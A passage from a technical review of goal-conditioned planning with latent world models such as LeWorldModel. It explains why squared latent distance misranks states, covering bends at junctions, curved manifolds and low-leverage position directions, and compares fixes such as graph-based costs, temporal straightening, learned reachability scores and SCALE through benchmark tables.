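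A short argument shows why no more will fit. Every other branch must be at least 90° from a chosen branch, and only one can point exactly opposite it. The rest can be projected onto the $D-1$ dimensions perpendicular to the chosen branch. Before projection, they could lean only away from the chosen branch, so removing that lean cannot bring any two of them closer than 90°. A single dimension holds two branches and each further dimension adds at most two, so at most $2D$ fit. Rankin proved this bound in 1955. *Perron and Frobenius meet Carathéodory* (Naszódi and Polyanskii, 2019) gives short proofs of it and of a companion result that only $D+1$ directions fit if every angle must be strictly wider than 90°.

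Wu and colleagues call this limit "angular capacity". LeWorldModel's 192 dimensions allow 384 branches at one point, far more than any of the test tasks requires, so a shortage of dimensions is an unlikely cause of its failures. How training arranges the branches matters more, and nothing in LeWorldModel's training objective requires right angles between them. Small deviations from right angles have little effect, though. With $c = 0.01$, the order reverses only at distances from the junction less than a hundredth of the goal's, and most planners would imagine moving farther than that.

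### Six corridors, three arrangements

To separate the effect of the number of dimensions from that of the arrangement, Wu and colleagues built a star of six corridors, each of length 1 and divided into steps of 0.05. They placed it in the latent space by hand in three ways. The first was a flat regular hexagon, with 60° between neighbouring corridors. The second was the same hexagon with a third coordinate that was always zero. The third used all three dimensions, with two corridors pointing in opposite directions along each axis.

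They tested every ordered pair of different corridors with ten start and ten goal positions, for a total of 3,000 problems per horizon. The planner examined every state within its horizon, chose the one with the lowest squared distance to the goal, took one step and planned again, for up to 100 steps.

| Arrangement | Success, horizon of 1 step | Success, horizon of 6 steps | Outward ranked above inward, 1 step | Outward ranked above inward, 6 steps |
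|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat hexagon | 60.0% | 79.6% | 8.0% | 3.6% |
| Hexagon with an unused dimension | 60.0% | 79.6% | 8.0% | 3.6% |
| Two corridors along each of three axes | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The bend formula explains these numbers. In the hexagon, 12 of the 30 ordered pairs are neighbours, and with a horizon of one step the planner fails on all of them, so its success rate is 60%. Only 8% of the problems start close enough to the junction for the planner to retreat at once. In the other failures, the agent starts at or beyond the point where the score is lowest and gets stuck there. With a horizon of six steps, the planner solves 49% of the problems between neighbours: all those with the goal within 0.4 of the junction, and a few others that start close to it. By the same calculation, 13 steps would be enough to solve every problem in the study, although the longest routes take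 40.

The unused dimension doesn't affect the results because it doesn't change any angles. The coordinates are hand-made and the predictions are exact, so the results follow from the geometry. The study confirms the algebra but doesn't show how often trained encoders produce such bends.

### Beyond a single junction

Wu and colleagues limit their guarantees to single-point junctions and reversible movement. A doorway in TwoRoom, however, has width, so an agent can cut the corner. Trained latents can also curve where these corridors are straight, and in PushT the step distance differs by direction. If an agent cannot step back, staying still can rank above moving forward for the same reason that retreating can.

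A network with several junctions can fail even if each junction has fewer branches than the plane allows. Alamdari and colleagues describe a tree of 14 points in which no junction has more than three branches, below the plane's limit of four. The tree still has no straight-line drawing in the plane that makes all its routes self-approaching, because the angles needed at its six junctions add up to more than is available.

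The condition also compares only states along the same route, whereas a planner compares candidates on different routes. In the arrangement that scored 100%, the goal is at the end of one corridor. A state 0.1 along the opposite corridor is 1.1 from the goal and scores 1.21. A state 0.3 along a perpendicular corridor is 1.3 away but scores 1.09, so it wrongly ranks as closer. This does no harm in the star, because a planner that can predict reaching the perpendicular corridor can also predict going equally far towards the goal, which scores better. In a maze where a wall blocks the way towards the goal, there may be no such better candidate.

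In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested trained models on states from recorded episodes, with the goal a set number of five-action blocks later. They checked whether the latent distance to the goal was smaller from the next recorded state than from the previous one. On a medium-sized PointMaze, it was smaller 98% of the time with the goal three blocks away, 66% at six blocks and 32% at ten. On PushT, the share fell from 96% at three blocks to 60% at ten. On TwoRoom, it was only 62% at three blocks. The comparison resembles the one in the bend formula, but recorded agents do not always take the shortest route, so some of the next states may really be farther from the goal. The test also does not show that sharp bends caused the low percentages.

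A planner may not need to order candidates correctly every time. Sakib and colleagues prove that if each decision brings the agent closer to the goal by some fixed amount on average, the number of decisions it needs grows in proportion to the distance. With no average progress, the agent wanders, and the number grows with the square of the distance. For PointMaze goals 200 steps away, they estimate that about 71% of decisions would have to bring the agent closer to the goal. But the proof requires average progress from every position the agent can be in, and a sharp bend creates a position where a short-horizon planner makes none. In the hexagon, the planner first moved the wrong way in only 8% of problems but failed in 40%.

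## Distance through the latent space and distance along the states

The designer of a hand-built latent space can make a route bend as sharply as they like. To find out what a trained encoder does, You and colleagues mapped LeWorldModel's latent distance across TwoRoom. They placed the agent at 1,882 positions on a grid with 4-pixel spacing, rendered an image of each, encoded it and computed its distance to a goal. The distance is low near the goal, as it should be, but also in some regions far away. Agents get stuck in these false low-cost regions.

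In every failed episode, the agent stayed in one small area until it ran out of actions. You et al. describe three of these failures. The agent stopped in a far corner of the starting room in one, against that room's far wall in another, and in a pocket beside the doorway in the third. The shortest routes to the goals were still 83 to 109 pixels long, but two of the three stopping points were among the 5% of positions closest to the goal in the latent space.

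For one goal, they also compared the latent distance from each position to the goal with the length of the shortest route there. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the positions in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The correlation was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal but −0.17 over the whole map. The latent distance ordered positions reliably only at positions inside the task's 16-pixel success zone.

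The other three tasks have too many dimensions for a complete map, so You and colleagues compared all pairs of 10,000 recorded frames per task, about 100 million pairs. On every task, the median latent distance grew with physical distance over a short range and then levelled off.

### A floor plan folded up in 192 dimensions

The encoder preserves the agent's position. A TwoRoom image depends on only two coordinates, so the latents should form a two-dimensional sheet, and You and colleagues tried five standard methods of flattening it. Isomap, t-SNE and UMAP use each latent's nearest neighbours. All three recovered the two rooms, somewhat stretched, and distances in their maps had rank correlations of 0.81, 0.83 and 0.92 with distances in the room. The other two methods use the latents' overall spread. Principal component analysis keeps the two directions of greatest variance, and metric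 multidimensional scaling preserves every straight-line distance between latents as closely as possible. Both folded the room over itself, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.32.

You and colleagues infer that the latents lie near a thin curved sheet, or *manifold*. The sheet is almost flat between close neighbours, so straight-line distance closely matches distance along it. Over longer distances, the straight line leaves the sheet and passes through parts of the latent space that no image maps to.

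This produces a false low-cost region on, for example, a strip bent into a circle of radius 1 with a gap between its ends. The goal is at one end. A state at angle $\theta$ from the goal, measured along the strip, has a straight-line distance to it of $2\sin(\theta/2)$. This distance is 1 at 60°, 2 at 180° and 1 again at 300°. An agent at 300° has to travel five times as far along the strip as an agent at 60°, but both get the same score. As the far agent moves along the strip towards the goal, its score gets worse for the first 120°.

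Walls cause ranking shortcuts even when the sheet is flat, as in the U-shaped corridor. The scaling result suggests that TwoRoom's latents also bend. If they formed a flat floor plan with a wall in it, a method that preserves straight-line distances would have reproduced that floor plan.

The regulariser is a plausible cause of the bending. SIGReg pushes the latents to spread equally in all 192 directions, but a flat sheet spreads in only two. Maes and colleagues suggest this mismatch as a reason why LeWorldModel does worse than other models on TwoRoom, its simplest task. *Sub-JEPA* (2026), which applies the Gaussian constraint to subspaces instead of the full latent space, reports more orderly latent paths on TwoRoom, based on visual inspection. Neither experiment directly measures whether SIGReg bends the sheet.

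Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Latent Space*, give a statistical account of the levelling off. Suppose the latents have mean zero and variance one in each of $d$ uncorrelated directions, and let $\rho_h$ be the average correlation between latents $h$ steps apart. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_t - z_{t+h} \rVert_2^2 = 2d\,(1 - \rho_h).$$

As the correlation fades, the expected squared distance levels off at $2 \times 192 = 384$. Two independent draws from such a Gaussian lie 19.6 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0. If states far from the goal behave like independent draws, they all lie at about the same latent distance from it, and small accidental differences determine which looks nearest. On TwoRoom, Zhao and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's distances came close to this limit once states were a short physical distance apart. This account is compatible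 with the curved sheet, because a sheet that winds quickly through many dimensions would produce the same pattern.

Their own remedy is to train a second latent space on longer jumps and use it to choose intermediate goals. With TwoRoom goals 100 steps away and a budget of 125, this succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 41% for a version that kept the same short-range model but compared plain stacks of its latents. For the most distant states, the stacked latents put pairs in the right order 51% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 85% for the second space.

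Maes and colleagues could predict the agent's position from LeWorldModel's latents with a linear formula, at a correlation of 0.996. Two directions of the latent space therefore hold a nearly flat map of the room, which complicates the picture of a folded floor plan, although this map contributes only a small share of the distance between latents.

### Measuring along the sheet

If the sheet is nearly flat between neighbours, a long route along it can be measured as a chain of short hops. You and colleagues build their *Neighborhood Graph Cost* (NGC) on this idea, which they take from Isomap. The preparation happens once, after the world model has finished training:

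1. Choose 5,000 recorded frames, each from a different episode, and encode them. Their latents $v_1, \dots, v_{5000}$ become the nodes of a graph.
2. Join two nodes if each is among the other's 15 nearest nodes, and give the edge a length equal to the straight-line distance between them.
3. If the graph is in separate pieces, connect them with the shortest edges available.
4. Compute $D_{ij}$, the length of the shortest path through the graph, for every pair of nodes.

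During planning, NGC attaches the goal's latent $g$ to its four nearest nodes, $\mathcal{N}_4(g)$, and does the same for the last predicted latent $q$ of each candidate plan. The candidate's cost is

$$C(q,g) = \begin{cases} \lVert q-g \rVert_2 & \text{if } \lVert q-g \rVert_2 \le \min\{\rho_q, \rho_g\}, \\[4pt] \displaystyle\min_{i \in \mathcal{N}_4(q),\; j \in \mathcal{N}_4(g)} \big[\, \lVert q-v_i \rVert_2 + D_{ij} + \lVert v_j-g \rVert_2 \,\big] & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

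where $\rho_q$ and $\rho_g$ are the distances from $q$ and $g$ to their own 15th-nearest nodes. The first line applies when the two latents are so close together that the straight line is a good measure. The second adds up a hop onto the graph, a path through it and a hop off to the goal, and takes the cheapest of the sixteen combinations. On the bent strip, with nodes packed closely enough, the state at 60° would cost about 1.05 and the state at 300° about 5.24, which is the right order.

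NGC leaves the encoder, the predictor and CEM unchanged. It needs no actions and no information about which frame followed which. The table of path lengths takes up 100 megabytes, and a search takes at most 7% longer than with the ordinary distance.

You et al. compared the two costs on 300 problems per task and offset, trying each problem with three random seeds. On TwoRoom, the start and goal were always in different rooms. The table also includes a control that uses the graph's nodes but not its paths.

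| Task | Goal offset | Ordinary distance | Graph nodes, no graph paths | NGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 25 | 91.4% | 86.6% | 99.8% |
| TwoRoom | 50 | 65.9% | 69.0% | 100% |
| TwoRoom | 75 | 27.3% | 41.3% | 94.6% |
| Reacher | 25 | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Reacher | 50 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Reacher | 100 | 80.6% | 82.2% | 100% |
| Cube | 25 | 47.6% | 44.1% | 57.9% |
| Cube | 50 | 42.7% | 40.9% | 53.1% |
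| Cube | 100 | 34.8% | 33.0% | 50.6% |
| PushT | 25 | 90.6% | 88.2% | 91.2% |
| PushT | 50 | 43.3% | 40.7% | 63.1% |
| PushT | 100 | 12.8% | 9.8% | 27.9% |

The gains are largest where the goal is physically far away. In the farthest fifth of the TwoRoom problems, success rose from 7.6% to 91%, and in the farthest fifth on Reacher it rose from 60% to at least 99.4%. On Cube and PushT, NGC made no real difference in the nearest fifth. With the released LeWorldModel weights, the improvement on TwoRoom at offset 75 was nearly the same, from 28.0% to 95.1%, and the gains were also large in two further training runs. LeWorldModel's original protocol uses nearby goals, which leaves less room for improvement. Under that protocol, NGC added about 9 points on TwoRoom and 11 on Cube with the retrained model, and the differences on Reacher and PushT were too small to distinguish from chance.

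### Testing other explanations

NGC could have succeeded for a reason unrelated to curvature. Its cost includes the hop from a candidate's predicted latent onto the graph, so it penalises predictions that lie far from every recorded latent. That penalty could discourage prediction shortcuts even if the graph paths were useless.

The control version tests this possibility by keeping the same nodes and hops but replacing each path length $D_{ij}$ with the straight-line distance between the two nodes. On TwoRoom at offset 75, the control gained 14 points over the ordinary distance, and the graph paths added another 53. Elsewhere, the control gained little or did slightly worse. The penalty therefore explains a small part of the improvement on distant TwoRoom goals and almost none of the improvement on Cube and PushT.

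You et al. then replaced the learned predictor with an oracle that simulates every candidate in every CEM pass. This is slow, so they used 100 problems per offset and a single planner seed, and left out Reacher.

| Task | Goal offset | Ordinary distance, learned predictor | Ordinary distance, oracle | NGC, learned predictor | NGC, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 25 | 92% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
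| TwoRoom | 50 | 65% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| TwoRoom | 75 | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Cube | 25 | 44% | 56% | 59% | 76% |
| Cube | 50 | 44% | 52% | 53% | 71% |
| Cube | 100 | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| PushT | 25 | 90% | 94% | 88% | 95% |
| PushT | 50 | 43% | 58% | 61% | 84% |
| PushT | 100 | 14% | 13% | 28% | 36% |

On TwoRoom at offset 75, the planner with the ordinary distance reached only 19% of the goals, even though an oracle made every imagined outcome correct. With NGC and the same oracle, it reached all of them. Wrong predictions cannot explain that gap, so it is the clearest measurement of ranking shortcuts in a trained model. With NGC and the learned predictor, six TwoRoom attempts still failed because wrong predictions left the agent stuck against the wall beside the doorway. On Cube, both the distance and the predictions caused failures. At offset 100, switching to NGC raised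 success from 31% to 50%, and correcting the predictions as well raised it to 74%.

A larger search did not make up for a poor cost function. When You and colleagues gave CEM four times as many candidates at the longest offset of each task, success with the ordinary distance rose by at most 3.2 points. A more thorough search finds low scores more reliably, but that does not help if the reachable states with the lowest scores are in the wrong place.

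That experiment is less informative about nearby goals. At offset 25, the recorded actions fit within the planning horizon and end at exactly the goal image, so under an oracle they would score zero. A perfect search would find them or an equally good plan. The planner with the ordinary distance and the oracle still failed on 16 of 100 TwoRoom problems, so CEM missed the plans that score zero. The regions with misleadingly low scores probably drew its samples away from those plans. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (Fu and Ning, 2026) gives further evidence that the search method can matter. With 128 candidates per pass and the same LeWorldModel weights, CEM solved 76.7% of its TwoRoom problems and MPPI solved 92.0%.

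### How perfect predictions lowered success

With the ordinary distance, the oracle did worse than the learned predictor at all three TwoRoom offsets. You et al. examined the oracle's 16 failures at offset 25. The learned predictor had solved 11 of those problems, and in all 11 the agent guided by the oracle stopped beside the doorway, 32 to 68 pixels from the goal.

On a straight line from each stopping point to the goal, the true latent distance first rises, then falls below its starting value only close to the goal. Correct predictions include this rise, so a plan that stays put scores better than one that advances modestly.

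A prediction error can help the agent get past a point where the latent distance to the goal rises before it falls. Suppose that, with accurate predictions, staying would score 10 and advancing would score 12, where lower is better. If the predictor underestimates the score for advancing by 3, that plan scores 9 and the agent moves on. Underestimates like this also create prediction shortcuts, but here the movement is possible and the error happens to cancel a fault in the distance. You et al. offer this as a possible explanation and did not measure the errors in the 11 cases. In the other direction, the oracle solved three of the eight problems on which the learned predictor had failed.

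### Graph edges that cross the wall

NGC relies on straight-line distance for its short hops, so a ranking shortcut can reappear within a single edge. In the U-shaped corridor, the start and goal are one unit apart across the wall, the same distance as neighbouring cells within an arm, so a graph with one node per cell could join the start directly to the goal. With a node every tenth of a unit and five neighbours per node, the graph follows the corridor because the nearest nodes all lie in the same arm. With fifteen neighbours, the two ends of the corridor have too few close nodes in their own arms, so the graph joins them across the wall and gives a distance of 1 for a route that is 9 units long.

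You et al. found the same pattern on TwoRoom when they varied the graph. All these results use offset 75, one set of 100 problems and three planner seeds.

| Nodes | Neighbours per node | Edges across the wall | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | None | 96.0% |
| 5,000 | 10 | None | 98.0% |
| 5,000 | 15 (standard) | None | 95.7% |
| 5,000 | 30 | Present | 69.3% |
| 5,000 | 60 | Present | 45.0% |
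| 2,500 | 15 | One | 73.3% |
| 1,250 | 15 | Present | 64.3% |
| 625 | 15 | Present | 57.0% |

Even the worst graph beat the ordinary distance, which reached 23.7% on these problems. At offset 25, success never fell below 95%.

You and colleagues call the link between these edges and the lower success rates an association. A graph with fewer nodes also covers the room less densely and attaches candidates to different places, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of one bad edge.

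Stronger evidence came by accident from another experiment, which repeated the evaluation with a third training run. One of that run's three graphs was the standard size but still contained two edges across the wall. The success rate was 16% on the 33 problems whose shortest graph path used one of those edges and 96% on the other 67. The models from the other two training runs solved at least 93% of the same 100 problems, so the 33 were not especially hard in themselves.

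In TwoRoom, anyone can check the edges against the floor plan. A robot-arm task has no such picture, and the length of an edge doesn't show whether the movement it represents is possible.

### Training the paths to be straighter

NGC accepts the sheet as it is and measures along it. Temporal straightening, the method of Wang and colleagues that penalises bends in latent paths, changes the encoder instead. For three consecutive latents, let $v_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$ be the first movement and $v_{t+1} = z_{t+2} - z_{t+1}$ the second. The curvature term is

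$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{curv}} = 1 - \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t \rVert_2 \, \lVert v_{t+1} \rVert_2}.$$

It is 0 when the path continues in the same direction, 1 at a right angle and 2 when the path reverses. Training adds this term, with a small weight, to the prediction loss.

Their theory concerns how easily a planner can optimise the cost. They assume linear dynamics, $z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t$, with as many action dimensions as latent dimensions and an invertible $B$. Straightness is measured by $\varepsilon = \lVert A - I \rVert_2$, which is zero when latents move only in response to actions. Gradient descent slows down when the cost is steep in some directions and shallow in others. The *condition number* $\kappa$ is the ratio of the greatest curvature to the smallest non-zero one, and for a plan of $K$ steps with $\varepsilon < 1$,

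$$\kappa \le \kappa(B)^2 \left( \frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} \right)^{2(K-1)}.$$

With $K = 5$ and $\kappa(B) = 1$, the bound is about 142 for $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and about 5 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Straighter dynamics should therefore make gradient planning faster and more reliable. But with linear dynamics, the cost is a convex function of the actions, so every local minimum is a global one. The theorem explains why a planner reaches the minimum faster, but leaves open whether that minimum is in the right place when there are walls.

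The evidence on that second point is mostly visual. Wang and colleagues coloured each position in two mazes by its latent distance to a target and compared these maps with maps of the true number of steps. After straightening, the maps closely matched, although the training data contained inefficient paths.

Planning also improved. The results below use frozen DINOv2 features with a small trained network on top. Goals were reachable within 25 steps, and the agent carried out the whole plan without replanning. Each result is the average over three sets of 50 problems.

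| Task | Gradient descent, no straightening | Gradient descent, straightening | CEM, no straightening | CEM, straightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 80.0% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 100% |
| PointMaze, U-shaped | 44.0% | 94.0% | 75.3% | 94.0% |
| PointMaze, medium | 72.0% | 82.7% | 92.7% | 86.7% |
| PushT | 70.0% | 77.3% | 71.3% | 80.0% |

Gradient descent improved on all four tasks, as the theory would suggest. CEM improved on three but lost six points on the medium maze. With goals 50 steps away and regular replanning, an encoder trained from scratch improved from 48.0% to 98.7% success on the medium maze but only from 29.3% to 33.3% on PushT. Some of that encoder's improvement may come from correcting bad training. On Wall with goals 25 steps away, it succeeded 1.3% of the time without straightening, and Wang and colleagues suspect that its features had degraded.

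Fu and Ning added the curvature term to LeWorldModel and planned with CEM, choosing the weight separately for each task. Success rose from 76.7% to 97.3% on TwoRoom and from 63.3% to 73.3% on Cube. On PushT and Reacher it fell by two to three points, which is within the variation between runs. The paths became straighter on all four tasks. With MPPI, the TwoRoom gain was only five points, because MPPI already did well there without straightening. Part of the benefit for CEM on TwoRoom may therefore come from making the search easier.

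A path can also fold back even if every bend is small. If it turns by 10° in the same direction at each step, every pair of consecutive movements has a cosine of 0.985, but after 18 steps the path is heading back the way it came. The average cosine can also be high when a path has sharp reversals. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared LeWorldModel on Cube with two models that learn to recover the robot's actions from consecutive latents. One also learns to match the measured physical state.

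| Model | Average cosine between consecutive movements | Success on Cube, offset 25, budget 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.69 | 74% |
| Action recovery | 0.62 | 85% |
| Action recovery and physical state | 0.55 | 87% |

LeWorldModel had the straightest paths and the lowest success rate. In the episode that Liu and colleagues plotted, most of its movements lined up closely, but a few almost reversed direction. Its movements also used fewer dimensions, with 17 capturing 95% of their squared length, compared with 30 and 33 for the other two models. The comparison shows that average straightness is a poor predictor of success, but it does not establish that straight paths harm planning, because the other two models also differ in not using SIGReg.

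Fu and Ning's own method allows the path to turn when the actions turn. It trains the angle between two latent movements to match the angle between the actions that caused them. With CEM, it reached 92.0% on PushT and 95.3% on TwoRoom, compared with 86.7% and 97.3% for temporal straightening.

### Contact, one-way moves and new places

Both repairs work best when the agent moves smoothly. Even with NGC and perfect predictions, the planner failed on 64% of PushT problems at offset 100 and 26% of Cube problems. You et al. suspect that contact causes these failures. A gripper that holds the cube and one that almost touches it can have neighbouring latents, so they are close together in the graph, although only the first can lift the cube.

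One-way moves are a problem for any distance that is the same in both directions. NGC's edges have no direction, so it assigns the same distance to pushing a block forward and bringing it back. Wang and colleagues built a maze with an extreme one-way move, in which touching the right-hand wall instantly takes the agent to the left side. Straightening brought the latent distances closer to the true step counts. In the example they show, the agent used the teleporter to reach its target, whereas without straightening it got stuck in a corner. But the teleporter doesn't work in reverse, so if the two sides are close in the latent space, an agent on the left appears close to a goal on the right even though it has to cross the whole maze to get there.

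NGC has not been tested in unfamiliar surroundings either. You et al. took the starts and goals from episodes that the world model had trained on, although they kept those episodes out of the graph. If no recorded frame covers a goal's location, NGC still attaches the goal to the four nearest nodes, even if they are far away or on the other side of a wall.

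## Information the representation holds but the distance barely counts

LeWorldModel's latents contain a nearly flat map of TwoRoom in two of their 192 directions, and a planner could navigate using that map alone. But squared Euclidean distance weights all 192 directions equally, so differences in the other 190 can outweigh differences in the agent's position. Liangyu Li, Shengzhi Wang and colleagues give this explanation in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* and test it by changing what the planner counts.

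A latent with two numbers is enough to show the effect. Suppose the first number gives the agent's position and the second has no bearing on the task. Two plans end at these distances from the goal:

| | Gap in position | Gap in the other number | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.04 + 36.00 = 36.04 |
| Plan B | 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.25 + 34.81 = 35.06 |

In this ranking shortcut, the planner chooses plan B even though plan A ends much closer to the goal. A's advantage in position counts for only 0.21, while B's tiny advantage in the other number counts for 1.19. Position, the first number, makes up less than 1% of either score, although ranking the plans by that number alone would favor A.

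### Splitting the distance in two

The main test uses the distance-controlled TwoRoom set, on which LeWorldModel's planner solved only 1.7% of problems. The start and goal are in the same room in 20 of the set's 40 problems and in different rooms in the other 20, and both halves cover the same range of straight-line distances. The agent has 50 actions, CEM runs for ten passes instead of the usual 30, and the results are averages over three trained models. The wall is not the main obstacle, since the planner also fails when the start and goal are in the same room. One of the models solved only one of the 20 same-room problems and none of the 20 different-room problems.

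Liangyu Li and colleagues first checked that the latents hold the agent's position. They fitted a linear formula, $Wz + b$, that turns a latent $z$ into two coordinates. On 4,000 recorded states left out of the fitting, its typical error was 1.8 pixels, and it accounted for 99.8% of the variation in position (R² = 0.998). They then had the planner decode the position at the end of each predicted rollout and score the rollout by that position's distance from the goal's decoded position. Success rose to 94.2% with the same world model and search.

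The formula also shows which directions carry the position. $W$ has two rows of 192 numbers, and moving a latent at right angles to both rows leaves the decoded position unchanged. The two rows therefore span a plane that contains everything the formula uses. The matrix

$$P = W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1} W$$

projects any vector onto that plane. If $\delta = \hat z_H - z_g$ is the difference between a predicted endpoint and the goal, its two parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras

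$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 = \underbrace{\lVert P\delta \rVert_2^2}_{\text{position}} + \underbrace{\lVert (I-P)\delta \rVert_2^2}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

The two position directions made up 0.5–0.7% of the total. If all 192 directions contributed equally, two would make up 1.04%. The position directions are therefore somewhat weaker than average, but their share is small mainly because the total includes 190 other directions.

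The planner can use each part alone as its score. The last two columns below repeat the test with a formula fitted only on episodes that supplied neither a start nor a goal, and the final column uses 100 problems with longer routes.

| What the planner scores | 40 problems | 40 problems, formula refitted | 100 longer problems, formula refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full distance | 1.7% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
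| The position part | 90.8% | 89.2% | 92.7% |
| The remainder | 1.7% | 1.7% | 5.7% |

Dropping more than 99% of the distance raised success from 1.7% to 90.8%, and dropping the position part changed nothing. A larger search with the full distance did not help. With 1,000 candidates and 20 passes, one model reached 2.5% of the goals, the same as with the smaller search.

The position part works well even though straight-line distance between positions ignores the wall. In 47 of the 100 longer problems, the agent has to use the doorway. The shortest routes in that set take roughly 20 to 45 steps, so a 25-action plan covers a large part of them. Many plans can probably get through the doorway to places where the straight-line distance to the goal is lower than at the start.

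### Several scores for the same candidates

Like Zhang and Li, Liangyu Li and colleagues compared scores on a fixed set of candidates. They drew 300 random action sequences for each of the 100 longer problems and ranked each set with several scores. They also worked out where each sequence really leads and the length of the shortest route from there to the goal. The results are for one trained model.

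| Score | Rank correlation with the remaining route | How far down the ranking the best candidate came |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 0.018 | 31.7% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0.860 | 0.6% |
| Learned from elapsed steps | 0.729 | 3.9% |
| Learned from shuffled step counts | 0.119 | 34.0% |

The ranking by latent distance was almost unrelated to the real ranking. All four scores used the same predicted latents, so prediction errors cannot explain why one score worked and another did not.

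A bad score hurts planning mostly during the search, before the final choice. In a further experiment, the simulator picked the best sequence from the final CEM pass every time the agent replanned. The agent reached only 20.7% of the goals when latent distance had guided the search, compared with 99.3% when the learned score had guided it. Latent distance had led CEM to discard the useful sequences in earlier passes. The same may have happened in Gao and colleagues' oracle test.

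### Learning a score from elapsed steps

Fitting $W$ requires the agent's recorded positions, but training the *trajectory reachability model* (TRM) requires only the order of the frames. The TRM, one of several scores that researchers have trained on elapsed steps, is a small network that takes two latents, their difference and its absolute value in each coordinate, and returns a non-negative number. Liangyu Li and colleagues trained it on 100,000 pairs of states, each pair from a single episode, to predict the number of steps between them. The encoder and predictor are unchanged, and the planner uses the network's output for the predicted endpoint and the goal instead of their latent distance.

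Elapsed steps are only an upper limit on the step distance, but on TwoRoom they had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the length of the shortest route.

The training pairs have to include states that are far apart. If most pairs are close neighbours, the network learns to recognise small movements, but during planning it has to compare endpoints that may be a whole room away from the goal. The TRM is therefore trained on pairs whose separation is sampled from the full length of an episode. On the 40-problem set, this version reached 97.5% of the goals, compared with 36.7% for a version trained on the same number of pairs but with states never more than 50 steps apart.

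The main comparison uses the 100 longer problems, whose shortest routes are 120 to 205 pixels, with a budget of 50 actions. In the control, the network trains on the same pairs with their step counts shuffled. Each figure is an average over three trained world models.

| World model | Latent distance | TRM | TRM with shuffled step counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 7.0% | 96.7% | 0% |
| PLDM | 32.7% | 84.0% | 0% |

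The control shows that not just any extra network would have helped. For the LeWorldModel result, the training pairs also came only from episodes that supplied no start or goal.

Rescaling the latent's coordinates helps much less. Giving all 192 coordinates the same spread left success at 3.3%, and weighting each one separately, with weights fitted to the true route lengths, raised it to only 21.3%. This is probably because the position plane lies at an angle to the coordinate axes, so no set of per-coordinate weights can isolate it.

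The TRM depends heavily on what the recordings cover. In a test with one trained model, two versions of the TRM learned from the same number of pairs, with the same spread of time gaps. The version whose pairs often had an endpoint near the doorway reached 60% of the goals, while the version trained on pairs away from the doorway reached 7%. A related network, trained on true route lengths, still solved 70% of problems when the doorway moved to one new place and 44% when it moved to another, but it solved none when the wall was horizontal instead of vertical.

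### Where the gains shrink

The TRM also helped on another navigation task, TopoNav, a grid with two walls that each have a single narrow opening. It raised success there from 15.0% to 87.5%. Results on robot tasks were weaker and less consistent.

With the better of two network sizes, success rose from 88.7% to 94.0% on Reacher and from 6.7% to 11.0% on Cube. In a separate run with the same two sizes, success fell to 79.0% or lower on Reacher and stayed below 8% on Cube. Liangyu Li and colleagues do not explain the difference, so neither task provides good evidence for the method.

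For PushT they trained the network on true differences in the position and angle of the block and the position of the pusher, which makes it a more favourable test than one with elapsed steps. Adding its score to the latent distance had these effects:

| Goal offset on PushT | Action budget | Latent distance | Latent distance plus learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| 50 | 50 | 40.0% | 52.7% |
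| 75 | 75 | 16.0% | 22.0% |

At offset 50, the combined score's rank correlation with the real outcomes was 0.82, up from 0.49, but the agent still failed on almost half the problems. Better ranking helps only if the search finds a sequence that makes the right contact and the model predicts that contact correctly.

When TwoRoom goals were only 25 steps away, seven LeWorldModel checkpoints each solved 82% to 96% of 50 problems before switching to the TRM. The switch improved four of them by amounts that could be due to chance, left two unchanged and reduced the seventh from 90% to 60%.

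### Making the distance count the task

A designer can also train the encoder so that the ordinary distance reflects the task. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called SCALE in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*. They define *metric leverage* as the average contribution of one direction to the squared distance between two independent latents, which is twice the variance in that direction. A decoder can multiply a weak signal by any factor, so information with very little leverage can still be easy to read out.

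Their proof constructs such a case. Let $m$ independent directions with variance 1 hold irrelevant information, and let $q$ directions with variance $\alpha^2$ hold the task state. Dividing those $q$ numbers by $\alpha$ recovers the state exactly. Yet the correlation between squared latent distance and squared distance in the task state is only

$$\rho = \left(1 + \frac{m}{\alpha^4 q}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

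With two task directions out of 192, the correlation is 0.10 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.026 at $\alpha = 0.5$. The $\alpha = 1$ case is especially relevant because LeWorldModel's regulariser aims for equal variance in every direction.

SCALE adds one term, $1 - r$, to LeWorldModel's training loss. Here $r$ is the correlation between squared latent distance and squared distance in the task state, computed for each batch over 4,096 pairs of frames, half from the same short clip and half from different episodes. Training therefore needs the simulator's record of positions and angles, but planning still uses only images.

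Hu and colleagues compare SCALE with a control that uses the same records to train an extra network to read the task state from the latent. If making the state easy to read were enough, the control should plan as well as SCALE. "Agreement" in the table is the rank correlation between latent distance and task-state distance in frames not used for training. The planner was iCEM, a refinement of CEM, with 300 candidates and 30 passes. Goals were 25 steps away, with a budget of 50.

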